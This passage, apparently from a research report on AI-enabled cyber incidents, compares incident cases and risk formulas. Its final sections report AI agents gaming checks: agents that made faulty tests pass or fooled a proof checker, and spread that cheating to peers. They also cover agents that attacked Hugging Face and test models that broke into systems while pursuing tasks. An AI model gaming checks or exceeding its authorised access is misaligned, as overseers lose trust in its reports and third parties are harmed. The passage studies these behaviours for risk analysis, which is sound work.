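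The classification also depends on when the incident is coded. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, pointed to one engineer's laptop. Anyone filling in the form from that statement would probably have put "none" for the role of AI.

The model omits the outsiders who froze the stolen assets. They were neither attackers nor victims, but recovery depended partly on them. Recording vulnerability as a single entry also hides how uneven Binance's defences were. They worked in June, when the security team caught the infection, but replacing a computer can't take back what the attackers have learned. A form that covers only the theft would also leave out the 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea that Binance says it stopped during 2026, so it would give a poor idea of how often Binance's defences work.

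### PHP2Shell, a dangerous flaw with little known harm

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws faster than websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,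 but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

The intent entry needs at least two lines. The researchers who used AI wanted the flaws repaired. The people who attacked the decoys wanted to break into servers, but it is unknown whether they used AI or what they would have done with real servers. A database with one field for intent and one for AI use could combine the two groups and record PHP2Shell as an AI-enabled attack because AI assisted the repair.

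The model explains why the flaws caused so much alarm. Vulnerability was very widespread, at least some attackers had the means to exploit it, and some were clearly willing to try. All three determinants were above zero, yet the known harm was small. This is consistent with Coupland, who held that each determinant is necessary but not that any one is sufficient. But it shows that the model can predict little without data on how quickly websites installed the fixes and how many attackers were trying.

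Most of the known harm came from the precautions. People who temporarily could not use a website lost access to information, which the CyberPeace Institute lists as a social harm, though it was probably mild for most of them. The sites' owners were responding to what attackers might do with AI, so a belief about attackers' means was enough to cause some harm without an attack on those sites.

Coders could reasonably disagree about whether to count that harm. One might exclude it because the victims chose to limit access and suffered no cyberattack, while another might count it as an indirect result of the threat, since the sites would otherwise have stayed open. It seems best to record the loss but mark it as a result of the response. The hospital deaths that researchers linked to security changes after data breaches should be recorded the same way.

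It is also hard to say whether the precautions were excessive, because if they kept attackers out, the result would look much the same as if no attack had been coming. The entry for exploitation should carry the date 26 October and only medium confidence, because an intruder who plans to steal data later has good reason to avoid detection, and some websites take months to install a fix.

### The four cases compared

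The amount of work AI did is a poor guide to the harm in these cases. The largest measured loss came from the Binance theft, where the known use of AI was limited to one step. In the spying campaign, AI did most of the technical work, and the harm to people is unknown. Four hand-picked incidents can't show how AI and harm are related in general. But they do show that a yes-or-no box for "AI-enabled" would be nearly useless, because all four would get a "yes" even though the AI belonged to the victim in one case and to people repairing flaws in another.

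Much of the evidence also comes from companies with something at stake. Anthropic built the models in the first two cases, investigated both and published the main accounts. It may want its models to look capable and its investigations thorough. Binance may want the thieves to seem sophisticated. The accounts may still be accurate, and both companies disclosed embarrassing facts, but these interests are why so few entries in the table have high confidence. The confidence ratings are in brackets, and entries marked "unknown" have none.

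| | Spying campaign, 2025 | Claude test incidents, 2026 | Binance theft, 2026 | PHP2Shell, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Stolen data from a handful of organisations (medium); effect on people unknown | Stolen credentials, copied and deleted records (medium); effect on people unknown | About $6.34 billion taken (high), of which 45% frozen or intercepted (medium) | Temporary loss of access to some websites (medium); no mass exploitation reported by 26 October (medium) |
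| Intent | To spy (high); Chinese state backing (medium) | Staff: to test the models (high). Models: to finish the task, with varying disregard for harm (medium) | To steal (high); North Korean group (medium) | Researchers: to get flaws repaired (high). Attackers: to break into servers (medium) |
| Means | A professional team, common tools and AI labour (medium) | Capable models without safeguards, using mostly basic techniques (medium) | Months of deception, malware, stolen credentials and the victim's AI tool (medium) | Enough skill to exploit the flaws on decoy servers (medium) |
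| Vulnerability | Mostly unknown | Weak passwords and other basic weaknesses (medium) | Exposed engineers, an AI tool with wide reach, slow containment (medium) | Two critical flaws in very widely used software (high) |
| Role of AI | Attackers' tool; did most of the technical work (medium) | Carried out the attacks (high) | Victim's tool, in one step (medium); attackers' own use unknown | Researchers' tool for finding flaws (medium); attackers' use unknown |
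| Entry most open to dispute | Whether tricking Claude is a means or a vulnerability | What Mythos 5 was pursuing | Whether anyone hijacked the AI tool or just used it under an engineer's name | Whether lost access counts as harm from the threat |
| What the model omits | Detection by the AI developer; failed attempts | The testers' conduct; months without detection | Outsiders who froze assets; attacks that Binance stopped | The speed of repairs; the effect of precautions |

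## Can intent, means and vulnerability be combined into an estimate of risk?

Intent, means and vulnerability can all inform an estimate of risk, but they aren't enough to produce one. A record of the Binance theft can help explain why it did so much damage, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on backups also needs to know how likely an attack is in the coming year. A 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 50% chance of losing $200,000 both give an expected loss of $100,000. The form for classifying incidents could record the size of a loss after an attack, but it has no entry for the attack's probability.

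Coupland's claim that each determinant is necessary but not sufficient doesn't fill this gap, because it comes with no rule for combining them.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Risk analysts often combine likelihood and severity with this formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here "threat" means the probability that someone attacks within a given period, "vulnerability" the probability that the attack succeeds, and "consequence" the harm that a successful attack does. If a company has a 20% chance of an attack this year, the attack has a 25% chance of succeeding, and success would cost $4 million, the risk is:

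0.20 × 0.25 × $4 million = $200,000 a year

This looks like the intent, means and vulnerability model with different labels, but the terms don't match the determinants. Each determinant can affect every term:

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone wants to attack | How long they keep trying | Whether they want to steal, disrupt or destroy |
| Means | Whether they think they can succeed | Whether they can get past the defences | How much damage their tools can do |
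| Vulnerability | Whether the target looks easy | The target's flaws and defences | Missing backups; people who depend on the service |

An analyst therefore can't multiply scores for the three determinants and call the result a risk. The word "vulnerability" is especially easy to misread, because in the formula it covers only the chance that an attack succeeds. Hospital B's lack of usable backups would mostly count under consequence.

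### NIST's scales

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a method that is closer to the model. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, aimed mainly at federal agencies, gives five-level scales for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and for the severity of a vulnerability. This is a shortened version:

| Level (score) | Capability | Intent | Targeting | Vulnerability severity |
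|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (96–100) | Very sophisticated; can sustain continuous, coordinated attacks | To destroy or severely impede a core function | Persistently pursues one organisation, including its staff, suppliers or partners | Exposed and exploitable; no fix planned |
| High (80–95) | Sophisticated, with significant resources | To impede critical parts of a core function, now or later | Persistently pursues one organisation and its key staff | High concern; fix planned but not in place |
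| Moderate (21–79) | Moderate skill and resources | To get or alter specific sensitive information, or disrupt systems from a foothold | Uses public information to pick particular high-value organisations | Moderate concern; fix partly in place |
| Low (5–20) | Limited skill and resources | To get sensitive information or disrupt systems, without worrying about detection | Looks for easy targets within a high-value class | Minor concern; fix in place and somewhat effective |
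| Very low (0–4) | Very limited skill and resources | To disrupt or deface systems, without worrying about detection | May have no particular target | No concern; fix in place and effective |

Capability roughly corresponds to means in the model. Targeting has no equivalent, and it affects likelihood more than severity. Two gangs may have the same tools and the same financial motive, but a hospital is in much more danger from the one that has spent a month studying its staff.

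The intent scale is harder to use because it combines what attackers want with how much they care about secrecy, and it concerns disruption to the organisation. A ransomware gang could score "very high" for shutting down a hospital's core functions even if it only wants money. The Cyber Prep framework from MITRE, an American research organisation, defines the same three characteristics, but its definition of intent includes the consequences an adversary wants to avoid. That would distinguish a gang that hopes nobody dies from one that relies on people dying.

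An assessor using NIST's method first judges how likely someone is to start an attack, based on capability, intent and targeting, and then how likely the attack is to do harm once started, based on capability and vulnerability. One table combines these two ratings into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with the expected impact to give the risk. For example, if an attack is moderately likely to start, is highly likely to do harm once started, and would have a high impact, the overall likelihood and the risk are both moderate. If a new AI tool makes the attack highly likely to start, both become high.

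The tables make the method easy to repeat, but they don't produce a probability. NIST calls the result a likelihood score, and its model specifies no algorithm for combining the underlying values. The bands are also so wide that a tool could raise a gang's capability score from 25 to 75 and leave it at "moderate". The severity of a vulnerability partly reflects the impact of exploiting it, so an assessor who later scores impact separately may count the same harm twice.

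NIST avoids one problem in the theory of violence by treating accidents separately. Human errors and equipment failures get a score for the range of their effects, but not for intent. But an AI agent that breaks into a company during a harmless task doesn't fit any of NIST's categories well. NIST's adversaries are individuals, groups, organisations and states, while its software category covers failures due to ageing, lack of resources and similar causes. Only adversaries get a capability score, so an assessor who chose the software category would leave out the agent's capability, which may be the most important thing to know about it.

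### Why multiplying averages can mislead

In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised using the formula to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists. One of his main objections is that the formula's terms can be correlated. Suppose there are two equally common types of target. Attackers go after the first type with probability 0.8, and their attacks succeed with probability 0.8. For the second type, both probabilities are 0.2. Both averages are 0.5, so multiplying them gives a 0.25 chance that a randomly chosen target suffers a successful attack. The correct figure is 0.34, because attackers more often go after the targets where they are more likely to succeed.

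The true figure depends on which success rate belongs to which target. If attackers prefer the easier targets, it is:

(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.34

If they prefer the harder ones, it is:

(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.16

The averages are the same in both cases, but the true risk is more than twice as high in the first. Either pattern could occur in practice. Criminals looking for quick money may choose organisations with poor security, while spies may want secrets that are well protected.

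Such errors can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose every company in a second industry has a 0.55 chance of being attacked, and every attack has a 0.55 chance of success. The second industry's risk is about 0.30. An analyst who multiplied averages would estimate the first industry's risk at 0.25 and protect the second industry first. But if attackers in the first industry prefer easy targets, its true risk is 0.34, which is higher than the second industry's.

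In this example, an analyst who knows the rates for each type of target can fix the problem by multiplying them separately for each type and then averaging the results. But the data are rarely that detailed, and correlations can remain even within a single target. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a patient attacker who waits for a day when success is likely. A company's average success rate over the year would then understate the rate on the days when the attacker strikes.

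### When attackers respond to defences

A more fundamental problem is that attackers, unlike natural hazards such as storms, react to what defenders do. In what NIST calls "threat shifting", they may delay an attack, put more resources into it, change their methods or choose another target.

Suppose a gang has time to attack only one of two clinics and picks whichever is easier to break into. An attack would have a 60% chance of success at Clinic A and a 50% chance at Clinic B, and a successful attack would cost either clinic $1 million. Clinic A then improves its security, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%.

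| | Where the gang attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | Clinic A | 0.6 × $1 million = $600,000 |
| Afterwards, if the gang doesn't react | Clinic A | 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000 |
| Afterwards, if it picks the easier target | Clinic B | 0.5 × $1 million = $500,000 |

An analyst who assumed the probability of an attack on Clinic A stayed the same would estimate that the improvement saves $500,000, but the two clinics together save only $100,000. If Clinic B's patients had nowhere else to go and a successful attack there would cost $2 million, the expected loss would rise to $1 million. Clinic A would still be better off, so it would have good reason to pay for the improvement.

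Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis. If the same money could have cut the success rate to 35% at both clinics, the expected loss would be $350,000 whichever clinic the gang attacked. That is a better result than spending everything on Clinic A, but a defender who assumed the gang would never switch targets would not choose it.

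The gang switches targets because it has time for only one attack, but AI agents could let it attack both clinics. Clinic A's improvement would then reduce the expected loss from $1.1 million to $600,000, saving the full $500,000. Automation that lets attackers hit more targets might therefore make the formula a better guide to the value of defences, while also making the total risk much higher.

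Attackers may also learn things that defenders don't know. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack on city A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on city B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. Conventional analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends spending everything there. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defences saves 576,000:

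0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

This may be a bigger problem for cyberattacks than for bombs, because an attacker can often examine a copy of the target's software in private. An AI system that is good at finding flaws makes this research easier, so the defender's estimate of which attacks will work could go out of date more quickly.

### Replies to the critique

Barry Ezell and colleagues had defended the formula's result, the expected consequences, as a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) report Ezell's main objections to their paper. He argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have,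 and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

A counterexample shows that the formula can give the wrong ranking, but not how often it does. Brown and Cox also objected that nobody had shown the formula to work better than chance. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to their own methods, which require the defender to know what attackers want and what they could find out.

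The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) described a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence as a "philosophically suitable" way to break risk into parts. This is weaker than endorsing the product of the three, since a function could allow for correlations and for attackers' reactions. The review also warned, citing Cox, that pitfalls in using such tools are sometimes minor but might sometimes invalidate the results.

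The critique probably applies less to ordinary cybercrime than to terrorism. Terrorist attacks are rare and each depends on a few people's decisions, while thousands of criminals send phishing emails every day and most never study their victims. An analyst can estimate the rate of phishing from past attacks, although that rate will change. A state's attack on one country's power grid is much more like the cases that worried Cox.

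### Four factors and an invented case

SaferAI's approach to estimating the risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks splits the threat term in two. It multiplies the number of actors, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Suppose 100 criminals each make 2 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000:

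100 × 2 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $2 million a year

Now suppose an AI tool attracts more criminals, lets each of them work faster and makes their attacks better. There are 300 criminals making 4 attempts each, 10% succeed, and the damage from each success is the same:

300 × 4 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $24 million a year

The risk is 12 times as high, although no single factor has more than tripled. A policymaker who looked only at the success rate would see it double and miss most of the change. Halving any one factor, whether by keeping criminals away from the tool or by improving victims' defences, would save $12 million if the other factors stayed the same.

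They may not stay the same, and Cox's correlation problem appears here too. The 200 newcomers are probably less skilled than the original 100. If 10% of the original criminals' attempts succeed but only 4% of the newcomers' do, the total is:

(100 × 4 × 0.10 + 200 × 4 × 0.04) × $200,000 = $14.4 million

That is 40% less than $24 million. An analyst would need to know whether the 10% came from experienced criminals or from everyone using the tool.

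Multiplying the factors also compounds their uncertainty. If each of the four factors could easily be half or double its estimate, and the errors are independent, the total could easily be off by a factor of four. A range from $6 million to $96 million may still be enough to show that the risk has risen above $2 million, but it is too wide to settle whether a safeguard costing $20 million a year is worth the money.

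### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to nine kinds of attack. They chose common or realistic scenarios where they expected AI to help, and ranked the attackers by RAND's operational capacity levels. The last column shows their estimates of how the AI systems of late 2025 had changed the expected annual loss.

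| Attack | Attackers | Change in estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and fraudulent business emails | OC1 | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Increase |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Increase |
| Flooding a service with traffic to make it unavailable | OC3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against small businesses | OC3 | Increase |
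| Ransomware against large businesses | OC3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | OC4 | Increase |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | OC4 | Increase |
| Espionage | OC5 | Decrease |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues began with a baseline in which AI gave attackers no significant help. They took the numbers from incident data, case studies and expert review, using dollars as the only measure of harm. They then divided the attack into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between computers, and assumed that the attacker has to succeed at all of them. Small improvements can therefore add up. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the total rises to 59%:

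0.8^5 ≈ 0.33 and 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

A Bayesian network connects these quantities in a diagram. Each quantity has a range of possible values, and arrows show which quantities depend on which others. This network starts from the hardest task that an AI model can complete on either Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark of real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies the four factors and repeats the process many times, which gives a range of possible losses instead of one number.

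The weakest step in the estimate is inferring crime from benchmark results. There are no data on how many more criminals will attempt ransomware once a model can solve a particular puzzle, so Murray and colleagues asked experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then gave estimates again. The process took so long that they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses.

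For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. Where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk could be less than a tenth of the increase calculated from the human experts' estimates. The humans weren't entirely reliable either. One estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than at baseline, apparently without noticing.

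### How much the results show

The finding that risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios therefore depends heavily on simulated judgement. The two decreases are also doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, which is plausible for the models of that time. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This may explain part of the apparent decreases, because removing the small chance of a very large loss lowers the average even if nothing else changes.

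Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase, and the number of attempts was never the main one. They found no clear sign that AI was helping ransomware gangs move from small businesses to large ones, and mixed evidence for attacks on infrastructure. These are reasonable hypotheses, but an error in how the simulated experts estimate, say, the number of attackers could affect several scenarios in the same way.

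The study also leaves out several things that would change the total. It assumes that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, so it doesn't account for safeguards. It excludes entirely new kinds of attack and any defences that organisations might adopt in response to AI. It also doesn't treat rare disasters separately, even though one attack could cost more than hundreds of ordinary ones combined.

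Murray and colleagues' method addresses only part of Cox's critique. They asked experts to estimate the chance of each step succeeding if the previous one had, which allows for some correlation between steps. They also drew all the values in each simulated calculation from the same expert, so if an expert was pessimistic about two factors, the pessimistic values were used together. But the study doesn't account for attackers choosing a new target when a defender improves security.

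### Why intent has no entry of its own

Murray and colleagues considered making intent a separate dimension of each scenario, but decided they could infer it from the types of attacker and attack. If a criminal syndicate locks a company's files and threatens to publish them, it almost certainly wants money. If a state's most skilled hackers quietly copy documents from a defence company, they are spying. Adding intent would multiply the number of scenarios without telling the analyst much more, and there were already too many combinations to model.

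This inference is sensible for estimating losses from familiar crimes, but it has drawbacks. A state could use ransomware to destroy data while pretending to want a ransom, and the victim would then have no way to buy the data back. The inference also holds intent fixed within a scenario. If someone who would never have considered a cyberattack carries one out because a tool makes it easier, this appears as an increase in the number of actors and can't be distinguished from existing criminals gaining a new skill. Deterrence might work on the new attackers but not on the existing criminals.

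The inference would fail completely for the Claude test incidents, which looked like crime or spying even though nobody wanted a real attack. A risk model for such incidents would need to estimate how often an agent pursues its task recklessly, which depends on the agent's training and instructions and has little to do with the number of criminals.

### Newer models, older estimates

The AI capabilities in the study are now out of date. Its estimates for current AI assumed a model that could complete 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, which were leading scores when the team ran its calculations in October 2025. If the trend that AISI measured, a doubling in the length of cyber tasks every 4.7 months, had simply continued until December 2026, models could now do tasks about eight times as long:

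2^(14/4.7) ≈ 7.9

Several models have exceeded that trend. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes in a 2026 bulletin that Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's set of 95 short cyber tasks, more than any earlier model, and that GPT-5.5 did even better within weeks. According to Epoch AI, scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two models, and newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, show larger differences.

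Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a hypothetical AI that could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. This estimate was significantly higher than the one for 2025 models, and it is probably a better guide to the risk in late 2026. But once models can complete every task, the benchmarks can't distinguish a model that barely manages this from a much stronger one, so the method can't estimate how the risk grows beyond that point.

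In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a later post about the method, SaferAI's team concedes that relying on only two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation. The team is working on adding other evidence, including simulated networks like AISI's and analysis of what models do during tests. It doesn't seem to have published new estimates for the nine scenarios, so there is no good reason to quote the old ones as the current level of risk.

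### What safety frameworks and the EU Code assess

AI companies already have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, even without a good estimate of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, with safeguards for each, but no thresholds for the risk itself. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't depend on how many people want to attack well-protected systems or how many patients rely on them.

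The companies' threshold measures only means, but their responses to it also address intent and vulnerability. Vetting users is partly an attempt to exclude people with bad intentions, and giving defenders early access is meant to reduce vulnerability.

There is a reasonable case for capability thresholds, because a company can test a model's capability before release and controls it more directly than attackers' intent or targets' vulnerability. It may also be prudent to assume that someone will want to misuse a powerful model and that some targets will be vulnerable. But a capability threshold can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation regulators do set a limit on risk, requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Attackers, unlike aircraft parts, look for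 weaknesses in the safety analysis, so Cox's critique is a reason to doubt that anyone could set such a precise limit for cyberattacks.

One formula that Murray and colleagues describe, from work by Wisakanto and colleagues on AI risk in general, is closer to the three determinants:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The formula's three terms correspond loosely to means, intent and vulnerability. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of probability instead of exact figures, which suits the quality of the data. The formula also shows a limit of capability tests, which don't measure the second and third terms. Once a model with the dangerous capability is in circulation, the first term is 1 and the estimate depends entirely on the other two.

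The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places more emphasis on systematic risk modelling than the companies' frameworks do. It covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse a model, as well as the vulnerability of particular groups, so it nominally covers intent, means and vulnerability.

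A developer could model the risk of cyberattacks as carefully as SaferAI did and still assess mostly means, inferring intent and leaving out defenders' reactions. Developers also lack much of the data they need. They can test their own models, but police forces are better placed to estimate how many criminals want to attack hospitals, and health ministries could find out how many hospitals have no usable backups.

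## Where does the comparison with disease hold, and where does it fail?

People compare cyberattacks with both infections and injuries, often without saying which they mean. An infection passes from one host to the next, so each case can cause more. An injury, such as a broken leg, happens when someone or something damages a body, and it doesn't spread to other people.

The intent, means and vulnerability model fits the injury comparison. Coupland based it on wounds, and it doesn't require one attack to lead to another. The infection comparison is more familiar, largely because of the term "computer virus". *Contagion on the Internet* (Wassenaar and Blaser, 2002), a letter to a medical journal, called computer viruses "strikingly similar" to microbes in their virulence, spread and evolution. That comparison is reasonable for a program that copies itself from file to file but poor for a gang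 that steals one hospital's records, because the theft doesn't spread to other hospitals.

### Is violence itself a disease?

Williams and Donnelly's *Is violence a disease?* reviews a similar argument among public health researchers. The psychiatrist James Gilligan says violence is literally a disease. The epidemiologist Gary Slutkin considers it contagious because it clusters, spreads and passes from person to person. He argues that a previous violent act predicts the next one just as well as exposure to flu predicts flu. He therefore tries to prevent violence by changing the social norms that make it seem acceptable.

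The psychologists Steve Reicher and Clifford Stott object that not everyone who sees violence copies it. This objection is weak because, as Williams and Donnelly reply, not everyone exposed to flu catches it either. John Drury and Fergus Neville make a better objection, which is that "contagion" suggests people pick up violence without thinking, whereas a violent act can mean something to the person who commits it. Unlike catching flu, committing an assault requires a person to act.

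The World Health Organization classes violence as non-communicable, alongside conditions with many causes that build up over a lifetime. This fits research showing that children who grow up with violence are more likely to become violent themselves, though most don't.

A third group of researchers treats violence as a kind of injury. This usefully moves attention from the attacker's moral state to things that someone could change. But violence prevention has few equivalents of the bicycle helmet or the stair gate, which researchers can test fairly easily. Williams and Donnelly conclude that violence has features of both kinds of disease, and that finding out what prevents it matters more than classifying it.

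Analysts can choose between the disease and injury comparisons for each cyberattack, rather than for the whole category, by asking whether it made further incidents more likely, and how. If it did, they should look for a chain of cases to interrupt. Otherwise, the injury comparison is more useful.

### Where infection fits

The comparison with disease fits worms best. One infected computer infects others, the number of cases can grow exponentially, and protecting one machine also protects those it would have infected. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) states that patching could stop older worms such as WannaCry because they used a fixed set of flaws, whereas a worm driven by an AI model can tailor its attack to each target.

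The comparison is less obvious for shared software. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) describes how attackers who compromised the software company SolarWinds got into thousands of organisations through that single supplier. The customers didn't infect one another, so the attack was closer to an outbreak of food poisoning from a shared meal, even though it looks like an epidemic on a map.

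The distinction affects the response, because isolating patients from each other does little against bad water. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow traced cholera deaths to a public pump, and the outbreak ended after officials removed the handle. He also compared the customers of two water companies. *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* (Shostack, Camp and colleagues, 2025) reports 14 times fewer cholera deaths among customers of the company that drew its water further upstream. The equivalent for shared software is to repair or withdraw the supplier's product, and to compare organisations that use it with similar ones that don't.

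Behaviour can also pass between AI agents that read each other's work. This case is newer, and some of the evidence for it comes from controlled experiments.

### Cheating among 20,000 agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, so an agent that made the faulty test pass was cheating. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

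The experiments concern cheating, not attacks. No agent broke into anyone's system, and nobody was harmed. The total of 20,111 agents is also easy to misread, because Vaid counted an agent again in each round of the longer experiments, and about 80% of the total came from a single OpenAI model.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the agents produced the record themselves, and those who saw only honest work may often have had problems that were harder to cheat on. A later experiment gives better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Vaid planted the record and varied only the number of accepted cheats in it. Going from none to one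 raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the same model, from 9% to 86% in a second and from 17% to 58% in a third.

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. A rejected cheat still shows them the method. The idea of permission resembles Slutkin's account of norms, except that here an automatic check created the norm by accepting bad work.

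Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

This looks like an epidemic curve, but contagion can't explain all of it. Each network had 191 agents that were free to choose, so 11% is about 21 agents. At most six of them could have seen the planted cheat:

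0.11 × 191 ≈ 21 and 21 − 6 = 15

So about 15 agents per network must have started cheating without copying anyone. Vaid noticed such cases and ran another experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing honest teammates fail, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The faulty test was therefore partly a common source, like the pump, and fixing it would have removed the reason to cheat.

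The spread also depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem in the network experiment, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

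The main lesson for the intent, means and vulnerability model is that seeing a cheat changed the agents' intent, even though their training, tools and instructions were the same. An analyst who codes an AI agent's intent after a real incident should therefore record what the agent had seen other agents do.

### From cheating to real incidents

Something similar may have happened in a real attack. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. But it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways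 to cheat. Their presence on the board therefore doesn't show that they picked up the behaviour from each other there, just as finding sick people in a clinic doesn't show that they infected each other there.

Wu and colleagues propose separating how often an agent starts doing something unsafe from how often it adopts another agent's unsafe plan. In their tests of four models, agents did something harmful in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases after inheriting another agent's unfinished harmful work. If those rates are typical, testing agents one at a time could miss most of the danger. However, the researchers supplied the harmful work themselves, and they say they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

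A milder case occurred at Google DeepMind among 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. Some learned to fool the checker, and the system automatically added their accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about 14% of the agents cheated.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that prompts and ideas can spread through small teams of agents, and along chains of brief meetings, by getting each agent that adopts them to pass them on. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. The messages often changed as agents retold them, sometimes until little of the original idea was left. Agents with a task were less susceptible than idle ones.

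A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and warned agents often persuaded others to drop the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Vaid's results also support warning agents early. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% instead of 30%, but had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat.

### Herd immunity and an attacker who searches

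Vaccination protects people who haven't had the vaccine, because an infected person meets fewer people who can catch the disease. Suppose each case would infect three others if nobody had protection. If a share *v* of the population is fully protected and people meet at random, each case infects 3 × (1 − *v*) others. The disease dies out if that number is below one:

3 × (1 − *v*) < 1, so *v* > 1 − 1/3 ≈ 67%

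The same arithmetic works for a worm that picks its targets at random. In a population of 1,000 organisations with 80% protected, each case would infect 0.6 others on average, and one initial case would lead to about 2.5 cases in total:

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

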